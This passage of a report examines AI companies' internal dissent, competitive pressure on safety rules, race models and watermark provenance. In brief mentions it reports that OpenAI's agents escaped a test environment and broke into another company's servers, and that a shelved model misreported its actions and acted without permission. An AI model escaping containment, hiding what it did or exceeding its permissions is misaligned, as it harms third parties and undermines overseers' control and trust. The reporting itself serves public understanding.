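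Jones urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft refused, he asked for disclosures on the product instead, Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports. He also alleged that the company's lawyers had blocked him from alerting the public to flaws in DALL-E 3. In February 2024 he met Senate staff, according to AP (2024). The next month he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He also complained that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for children despite what he said were known risks, CNN reported.

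### Meta's reviewed and approved rules

Meta had a formal review, but it approved the rules that later embarrassed the company. In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to do. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

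The same document was stricter about images of celebrities. If a user asked for a topless Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, the chatbot could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The reviewers may have missed the passages in so long a text, or they may have read and approved them, in which case "erroneous" understates what happened. Either way, Meta had public policies against sexualising children while its internal instructions allowed chatbots to flirt with them, and no outsider could have discovered this by reading the public policies.

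Later court papers showed that some staff had objected to how Meta handled minors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but met resistance from the leaders of Meta's generative AI work. The disagreement was therefore partly about the remedy, since staff wanted an off switch for parents and management preferred to rely on limits in the chatbots themselves.

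### How dissent takes effect

A delay is often the easiest concession for objectors to win, because managers can postpone a launch without admitting that anyone was right. It also gives others time to object. Objectors can also push for a narrower scope, which lets the company keep most of its plan. OpenAI intended to launch adult mode without erotic images, voice or video, leaving only text, which would have avoided the worst risk of sexual deepfakes. No published account attributes that limit to a particular objector, so it may have been part of the plan from the start.

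Companies can be more reluctant to add safeguards that would reduce use of the product, as a switch to turn off Meta's chatbots might have. After the leak, Meta did block its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the January scandal.

When a dissenter resigns, those who remain lose an ally, and the resignation informs the public only if the person explains it. Heise, citing the Financial Times, quotes someone who reportedly left OpenAI over adult mode as saying, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". By contrast, three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December 2025, a few weeks before X added its "Edit Image" button, but the Washington Post does not report that they left in protest. Nolan (2026)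 reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts at xAI, publicly thanked Musk when he left in February 2026.

Disclosure works by bringing in people whom managers cannot overrule. Questions from Reuters led Meta to delete passages that its own reviewers had approved. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and hand over documents. He complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) that Meta had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light".

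Objections may also carry more weight when a company has agreed beforehand on a test that a product must pass. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had got worse at being honest about its actions and at asking permission before taking them. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, discussed the decision on the record with the Wall Street Journal. The story did not have to be leaked, perhaps because it reflected well on the company.

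### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

On 2 October, within days of that decision, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, both sides gave their accounts in public.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the information was.

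Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

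Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. The messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation might settle the question, but neither is public. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports that the researchers fear a "chilling" effect. Whoever is right, employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an outside evaluator may well decide to tell evaluators less.

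The adult mode debate had a similar dispute. In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the feature. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", as quoted by Landymore. Her opposition to the feature does not by itself show why OpenAI fired her.

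### How good is evidence about internal debate?

People who leak choose what to leak, and former employees may resent their old employer, though they may also be the only people free to describe it. Sourcing can vary a great deal within one article, so it helps to weigh each claim separately. For example, The Washington Post obtained a copy of xAI's waiver and confirmed it with two former employees. Two people told the Post the size of the safety team. The article's most dramatic figure, that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, was one worker's estimate.

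A claim can also become stronger when it is retold. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's age software had misjudged 12% of minors "at one point", whereas Futurism wrote that it "has been misclassifying" them at that rate. Futurism's wording makes a past error rate sound current.

A leaked document is usually better evidence than a leaked opinion, especially when the company confirms it, as Meta did. The programmer Simon Willison called such rulebooks "some of the best documentation out there" of how AI systems can be expected to behave. Willison (2025) also wanted companies to be more open about these decisions. Meta's document shows what the company permitted, but not how often its chatbots did it. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" behaviour.

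Executives remember selectively, in their company's favour. Abram had invited Altman to name a decision that reflected well on him, and Federighi recalled a debate that ended in restraint. Such remarks are most believable when they go against the company's interest, as when Altman admitted to being tempted or Meta's spokesman conceded that the company had enforced its chatbot rules inconsistently.

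Court documents are useful because the company did not write them for the public, but lawyers choose which ones to quote. New Mexico's attorney general was trying to win a case against Meta, and some of the evidence about Zuckerberg consists of employees describing his position to one another. Reuters put the curbs he blocked in its headline, while Engadget also stressed that he opposed explicit chats with minors, so the two reports give rather different impressions of him.

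A trial at least lets the company respond. The New Mexico jury heard from Meta's executives as well as whistleblowers and saw a good deal of internal correspondence, according to The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. In March 2026, it found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta said it would appeal (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). The verdict concerned Meta's platforms broadly and does not establish that every account of the chatbot debate was accurate.

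Some internal debates leave no public evidence. If an employee talks a manager out of a harmful feature before anyone announces it, neither has much reason to tell a reporter. The adult mode case is public largely because Altman promised the feature first. The known cases therefore can't show how often dissent succeeds, and they probably make it look less effective than it is.

Jones's complaint was the easiest to check because it was about a tool anyone could use. According to Windows Central, CNBC tried Copilot and got images similar to those he had described. The test confirmed the fault he had reported, but it could not show what Microsoft's managers had told him about it.

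## How does competition act on a stated principle?

When OpenAI began allowing pictures of public figures in 2025, The Decoder suggested that less restrictive rivals might have put it under pressure. The same could be said of most of the looser rules described so far. The argument has three steps:

1. Restraint costs a company users, because people who want the missing feature go elsewhere.
2. Once rivals offer the feature, most of the harm happens anyway, so one company's restraint prevents little of it.
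3. A company that pays a lot to prevent a little eventually gives up.

Nobody in this story has to be cynical. A manager who sincerely wants to reduce harm could accept every step.

### One company

Whether a company keeps to a stated principle can depend on what its rivals do. As an invented example, suppose a feature would cause 100 units of harm, and 90% of that would occur through rivals even if one company held back. Holding back then prevents 10 units of harm. If the company would lose 20 units of business by holding back, and it weighs a unit of harm the same as a unit of business, it will launch the feature. If only 50% of the harm would occur anyway, holding back prevents 50 units, so the company will hold back. The break-even point is 80%, where holding back prevents 20 units of harm.

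The numbers are illustrative, since real harm and revenue don't come in the same units. The result also depends on how much the company cares about harm to other people. If it gives that harm half the weight of its own losses, it will drop the restraint as soon as more than 60% of the harm would happen anyway. An outsider who hears "everyone else does it" therefore can't tell whether the company has estimated its rivals' effect correctly or just doesn't care very much about the harm.

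### Two companies

Rivals make the same calculation, so their behaviour isn't fixed. Suppose there are only two companies. The harm is 100 if both offer the feature, 90 if one does and zero if neither does. A company that holds back alone loses 20 in business to its rival. If both hold back, users can't switch to a rival that offers the feature, and each company loses only 5. The table gives the result for one company, which again counts harm and business equally.

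| | Rival holds back | Rival offers the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | −5 | −110 |
| Company offers the feature | −70 | −100 |

The company does slightly better by offering the feature if its rival offers it, but much better by holding back if its rival holds back. Each therefore copies the other, and they can get stuck offering the feature at −100 although both would prefer to hold back at −5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A believable promise by one company to hold back would be enough for both to do so.

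A promise isn't enough if the companies care less about the harm. If each gives harm only a fifth of the weight, a company whose rival holds back ends up at 2 by offering the feature (20 in new business minus 18 for the harm) and at −5 by holding back too. Each company will offer the feature whatever the other does, and both end up at −20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to avoid it the companies need a penalty for offering the feature, which with these numbers must be greater than 7. The waiting game turns into the prisoner's dilemma when the weight on harm falls below about 28%.

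If only 50% of the harm would happen through the rival, and the companies again count harm in full, each does better by holding back, whether or not the other does.

### The safety-race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general version of this problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

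In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

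When two teams compete and *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. The model covers only information about who is ahead, so this result doesn't justify corporate secrecy in general or count against publishing the results of safety tests.

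The model in *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only one team can win, that skimping on safety helps a team win, and that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for the others. The market for generative image tools has no single winner, and a company can enter it years late, as Apple did, so the pressure to cut corners should be weaker than in the model. But the harm from a sexual deepfake falls mostly on the person pictured, so a company has less to fear from its own product than the teams in the model do. The paper supports the general idea that more rivals and fiercer rivalry can reduce safety, but it can't predict what a maker of image tools will do.

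### Does restraint cost users?

Competition can hurt the reputation of a company that keeps to its principle, at least among reviewers. TechRadar's *Congratulations, Apple Intelligence can now effectively generate fake images* (2026) described Apple's earlier AI as "so carefully applied that it seemed woefully behind the competition". The reviewer, Lance Ulanoff, was uneasy about the new photorealistic pictures, but admitted that people like him had asked for them: "We all said Apple was behind." His review is evidence that Apple faced pressure, but not that it lost sales.

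Sam Altman suggested that restraint, such as leaving a "sex bot avatar" out of ChatGPT, benefits OpenAI in the long run because the company's "long-term incentive" is to stay aligned with its users, according to 404 Media. Investors can also encourage restraint, as some did when they questioned ChatGPT's adult mode. Apple now offers proof that a photograph is genuine as a feature of its newest phones.

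A company's commercial reasons for restraint depend largely on whom the restraint protects. Users may reward a company for protecting them, and business customers have good reason to avoid a tool that could embarrass them. But a student whose classmates make a fake nude of her probably didn't choose the tool, so companies have weaker commercial reasons to protect her than to protect their own users.

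### Would the harm happen anyway?

Some kinds of harm would probably be almost as common even if one company refused to assist with them. A skilled fraudster, for example, will find another voice-cloning tool. Someone acting on impulse may not bother to look for another, so a limit on a tool already on their phone can prevent more harm than the number of alternatives would suggest.

404 Media reports that users have erotic conversations with Claude, Gemini and Grok whether or not the terms of use allow them, so a company's rule fails to prevent some of the harm on its own product. But 404 Media also argues that other companies follow OpenAI because it has the largest share of the chatbot market. If so, a market leader's restraint prevents harm beyond its own product, because it also delays its competitors.

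In Reuters' test in early 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests for degrading images of real people that Grok fulfilled. This counts somewhat against the competition argument, because one permissive rival did not lead the others to drop the limit they shared. Their makers may have kept it because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or because they thought the business wasn't worth having.

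Researchers could estimate how much harm moves elsewhere when a tool closes or becomes stricter. For example, they could compare how many fake videos of real people circulated before and after Sora closed in April 2026, and which generators made them. Similarly, sexualised images from the @Grok account fell after xAI's January restrictions, but researchers would need to count such images on other services in the same weeks to learn how much of the activity moved there.

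### A model that OpenAI did not release

A company can hold back in a fierce race, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become less honest about its actions and less likely to ask permission. The model had commercial value because it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. Zeff called it "a rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI confirmed the decision at an inconvenient time, a day before its annual developer conference (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026).

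But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, placed OpenAI's decision within a wider industry push to slow down. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had both joined calls for a slower pace earlier that month. In the two-company model, holding back becomes easier in this situation.

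Customers would also notice these faults. A model that misreports what it has done, or uses outside services without asking, is a worse product for the person paying for it. So although the case shows that competitive pressure doesn't always override a stated principle, it is weaker evidence about features that please the user and hurt somebody else.

### Can rivals agree on a floor?

OpenAI has since asked for common rules, and its own losses help to explain why. In August, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable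 models in September, which set it back against competitors.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which praises competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". The document also calls for shared safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, as 凤凰网 reports. But it does not explain how anyone would enforce them.

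Without enforcement, the plan can work only if the companies are in the waiting game, where each is willing to hold back if the others do. If any of them would go ahead anyway to win business, the plan needs penalties. OpenAI had seemed to accept this in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by AI companies together with government measures that "shift incentives".

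Each company would also have to see whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split each word into many more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

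Companies that make image generators could more easily check whether rivals were meeting a shared minimum standard. If they all agreed to refuse sexualised edits of real people, any of them could test a rival's product by requesting such an edit of a volunteer's photograph.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI has written a version of the competition argument into its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If another developer releases a dangerous system in one of these areas without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements there. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then it must:

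- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the change, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

In April 2025, Fortune reported criticism that centred on the sentence "we may adjust our requirements", which also appears in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The full clause is much stricter than that sentence alone, but its weak point is the word "meaningfully". In the example with one company, loosening raises the harm from 90 to 100, and the framework gives no way to decide whether such an increase is meaningful.

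OpenAI says it must stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards. But the developer with the weakest safeguards could not use such a clause to weaken them further. If every company adopted the clause, they could not take turns weakening their safeguards below one another's, which is how Armstrong and colleagues imagine a race reaching its dangerous end point. The remaining danger would come from a developer that had never adopted the clause.

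Rivals' safeguards can also affect OpenAI's launch decisions through a part of the framework where these conditions do not apply. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for launch. Among other things, it must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that competitors are publicly known to use. A rival with weak safeguards could therefore make a launch look more acceptable without OpenAI having to announce any change.

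The clause doesn't apply to deepfakes, so it can't explain OpenAI's looser image rules. OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from the same framework, neither of them competition: persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", since a problem that needs a response from society may need one from OpenAI as well.

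In May 2026, OpenAI returned to a related subject, "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework stayed in place alongside it.

The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied it to designate Astra as the first OpenAI model with a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI is preparing a replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 28 September the company was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It will be worth checking whether the next version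 keeps the clause on rivals.

OpenAI once made the opposite kind of promise about how it would respond to rivals. Its 2018 Charter said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the safety-race model, this promise brought enmity close to zero, the condition under which teams choose full safety. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (index.vn) reports that the promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). index.vn infers that OpenAI now puts competitiveness first, which is plausible, although omitting a promise does not explain why it no longer applies.

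### How to tell competition from other causes

A company might also loosen a rule because its safeguards improved, its users asked for the feature, its models became capable of it, or the law changed. We would expect to see different evidence under each explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The change comes soon after a rival wins users with the feature | Rivals had offered the feature for years |
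| Better safeguards | The new protection works before the feature launches | The feature launches first |
| User demand | Requests rose before the change | Demand was just as high when the company refused |
| New capability | The company could not have built a good version earlier | Its earlier model could already do it |
| New law | The change matches the law's dates and territory | The same change appears where the law doesn't apply |

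Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but several possible causes often occur at the same time. A company's stated reasons are less useful, because it has little to gain from admitting that it copied a competitor. Internal documents reveal more, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit.

Comparing companies, or products within one company, can separate possible causes when timing can't. If two companies have similar technology but only one faces a permissive rival, that company should loosen its rules first if competition is the cause. If a company loosens its rules for one product but keeps them strict for another, even though rivals are more permissive in both markets, competition can't be the whole explanation.

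### What explains Apple's change?

Rivals' tools could make photorealistic pictures two years before Apple's could, so competition alone doesn't easily explain why Apple waited until June 2026. Apple caught up just as it gained new models built with Google, which makes the effects of competition and new capability hard to separate. However, Federighi's remark about what the 2024 model could do is evidence that capability wasn't the only cause.

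Better safeguards can't fully explain the change either, since the first Photos tools reached users weeks before the watermark did. Federighi said user demand was already very high in 2024. Apple did not attribute the change to a new law.

Comparing Apple's own apps is more informative. Rival phones could add invented objects to photographs, yet in 2026 Apple kept limits on its Photos app while letting Image Playground do almost anything. If competition alone had decided this, Apple would have had little reason to treat the two apps so differently. But the limits in Photos are less firm than Apple makes them sound. In a demonstration Ulanoff watched, Clean Up removed a large stuffed bear and invented the leg and socked foot of the boy sitting behind it.

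Competition probably made photorealism more attractive to Apple, and the new models made it practical. No one has shown which mattered more, how many customers Apple had been losing, or how much harm its cartoon styles had prevented. Apple's next change to Photos may be easier to interpret. If Apple raises the 25% limit on extending a picture soon after Google or Samsung wins customers with a bolder feature, competition will be the likelier cause.

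## Has the promise to label AI-generated content been kept?

Companies that make image generators have come fairly close to keeping their promise to mark what their models produce. Social networks, including some owned by the same companies, have done much worse at showing those marks to viewers. A hidden mark protects viewers only if it leads to a label they see, and companies have offered watermarks as a safeguard when relaxing other limits. Apple offered an invisible watermark when it stopped limiting users to cartoon styles and allowed photorealistic images. OpenAI promised a watermark on shared videos when it let Sora users animate photographs of their friends.

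### What did the companies promise?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint pledge in July 2023. The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" so that users could tell when audio or visual content was AI-generated. The companies would also build tools to determine whether a particular item came from their own systems. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. xAI is not among the 16 signatories.

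The commitment covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark, and it set no deadline for developing one. It also excluded content "readily distinguishable from reality", which probably included the cartoons that Apple's Image Playground made at first. It did not require social networks to show viewers anything, so a company could keep the commitment by marking every picture and putting a detector on its website, even if no viewer saw a label.

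The second pledge did include social networks. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an agreement on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. TV Technology's *Major Tech Companies Pledge to Combat Deceptive AI Content in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them, and Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* adds Snap, LinkedIn and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* later listed 27 signatories. Almost every line of the agreement's text, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), contains a qualifier.

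| | White House, July 2023 | Munich, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | "Develop robust mechanisms" for audio and visual content | "Working toward" machine-readable marks on realistic content, "as appropriate" |
| Detection | Tools to recognise the company's own output | "Seeking to detect" deceptive election content on the signatories' platforms |
| Showing viewers | No duty on platforms | May include "working to provide contextual information" |
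| Exclusions | Content that is clearly not real | Research demos and tools mainly for businesses |
| End | When regulation covers substantially the same issues | The end of 2024 |

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that the pledges in the Munich accord were unenforceable and gave no way to gauge the signatories' progress. Signatories published accounts of their work up to September 2024 in AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, but each company wrote its own. Because the accord has expired, a platform that fails to label a video in 2026 is not breaking it. But several platforms made separate promises with no end date in the same year as the accord.

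### How does an invisible watermark work?

Gowal and colleagues describe how SynthID's two programs, an encoder and a decoder, mark a picture and later recognise it:

1. An image model finishes a picture, *x*.
2. The encoder, *f*, changes the pixels very slightly to produce a marked picture, *f*(*x*).
3. People and apps alter the picture in ordinary ways, for example by compressing or resizing it.
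4. The decoder, *g*, calculates a score for how likely the picture is to contain the mark. It needs neither the original picture nor the prompt.
5. If the score passes a threshold, the detector reports a watermark. It can also read a short hidden message, the payload, which can distinguish one source from another.

Google trains the two programs to minimise the average value of

ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

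*τ* is an everyday alteration and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition keeps the mark invisible. In it, *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference Google will accept. A higher *ε* would allow a sturdier mark, but people might notice it. A longer payload makes the problem harder because the encoder has to hide more information in the same picture.

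Google sets the threshold after training. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more marks. Google first decides what rate of false alarms it will tolerate, then accepts the resulting rate of missed marks.

In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. They tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations and set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. It did worst on severe combinations of alterations, finding 98.06%. The best of seven other methods scored 90.62% overall at random strengths and 83.37% overall at the most severe.

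Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms if a platform checks every upload. The next table applies the 99.72% and 0.1% rates to a million images.

| Share of images with a mark | Marks found | Marks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 498,600 | 1,400 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,972 | 28 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 3 | 999 | 50% |

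If marked images are rare, half of the alarms could be wrong, and each wrong alarm would label somebody's real photograph as AI. Platforms therefore have a good reason to set a very strict threshold, which would make them miss more marks. Google's public detector could use a much stricter threshold than the one in the test. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the detector's documentation gives no accuracy rates, only a statement that false alarms happen in very rare cases.

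Google ran the tests behind the 2025 results and chose which alterations to include. The tests measure the effects of everyday alterations rather than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

Independent results for another company's watermark are much worse. GDN Online reports that in July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's Content Seal on 40 pictures from the company's Muse Image generator. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the detector failed on 55% of them. With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 69%. Meta had advertised that the watermark would survive cropping. It told Reuters that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove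 the signal.

In the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (2026), Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the university and had not evaluated Meta's tool, said that the effect of such edits depends on how a company designs its watermark. So we can't assume that Google's figures apply to Meta, or the reverse.

### How does signed metadata work, and how does it get lost?

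C2PA metadata, which companies also call Content Credentials, can hold more detail than a watermark. The software that makes or edits a picture writes a record of what it did. It then calculates a fingerprint of the image data, a short code that would change if the data changed, and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can run a program that recalculates the fingerprint, verifies the signature with the matching public key and looks up whether the key belongs to a trusted maker. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

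The record can be lost because it is stored beside the picture rather than in it. When a user uploads a photograph, a social network usually makes its own compressed copy, and if it copies only the picture, the record disappears. Copying the record as well is not enough, because compression changes the image data and the old fingerprint no longer matches. The network has to add a new signed record that refers to the old one.

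Ordinary users can lose the record just as easily. For *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter at The Decoder saved a Sora video from a web page in early 2026 and got a copy without credentials. ChatGPT also confidently said that a video had no credentials when it still did. A missing record therefore isn't evidence that a picture or video is real, and a chatbot's opinion can't replace a proper check.

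Marks also need a common format. Apple's 2024 metadata label used Apple's own system, and Weatherbed knew of no other major platform that used it.

OpenAI now combines metadata with watermarks. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata gives more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If a picture keeps only its watermark, people can learn much less about how it was made.

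### Who uses SynthID, and who can check for it?

Google first used its SynthID watermark on its own output. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and Google (2026) announced in May 2026 that OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting it too. OpenAI began watermarking images that month and added audio in July. Apple announced in June that its tools would add the watermark, and they began doing so that autumn.

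For years only Google and selected testers could run the detector. Google later built it into the Gemini app, Search and Chrome, and in early October 2026 it opened a website where anyone who signs in can check an image, video or sound file. Rijo reports that the site covered four companies at launch: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. ElevenLabs was not included, and support for Apple's pictures came later.

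The site shows one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that an AI tool using SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means very little, since the file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, may predate the watermark, or may have lost it. Google limits daily checks and bans automated bulk checking, so researchers can't use the site to survey a whole platform.

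Other companies run detectors for their own content. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed several of these detectors that summer.

| Company | Hidden marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, C2PA | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | SynthID, C2PA | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs |
| Apple | SynthID | Anyone, through Google's site |
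| Meta | Content Seal | Anyone, through Meta's preview tool |
| TikTok | Its own watermark, C2PA | Anyone, through a preview site |

Someone who doesn't know the source of a suspicious picture may have to try several of these sites. Nvidia has also built a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI in videos, whether or not they have a watermark. The company intends it for newsrooms and content moderators, but anyone can try a demonstration. EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the detector.

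Many generators still had no public detector after laws in California and the European Union began requiring them in August 2026. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 appeared to have none. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

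Public detectors can't replace labels because people rarely use them. Google's count of marked images and videos rose from more than 100 billion in May 2026 to more than 180 billion in October, or roughly 570 million new items a day, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google says people request about one million checks a day, so there is roughly one check for every 570 new marked items, and some of those checks are of unmarked files. Most viewers will learn that a picture is synthetic only if the platform checks it and tells them.

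### Why do companies score well on marking and badly on labels?

Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments an average score of 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, higher than for any other commitment. But half of the companies received full credit automatically because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of those eight to score zero.

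This score is based on four indicators: whether a company has a marking system for audio, has one for visual content, offers a detection tool, and works with others on standards. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published by the end of 2024. Apple's zero may therefore reflect missing documentation, because it was already adding a metadata credit to photographs edited with Clean Up. More importantly, none of the four indicators measures whether viewers see a label.

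Four audits in 2025 and 2026 did ask that:

| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
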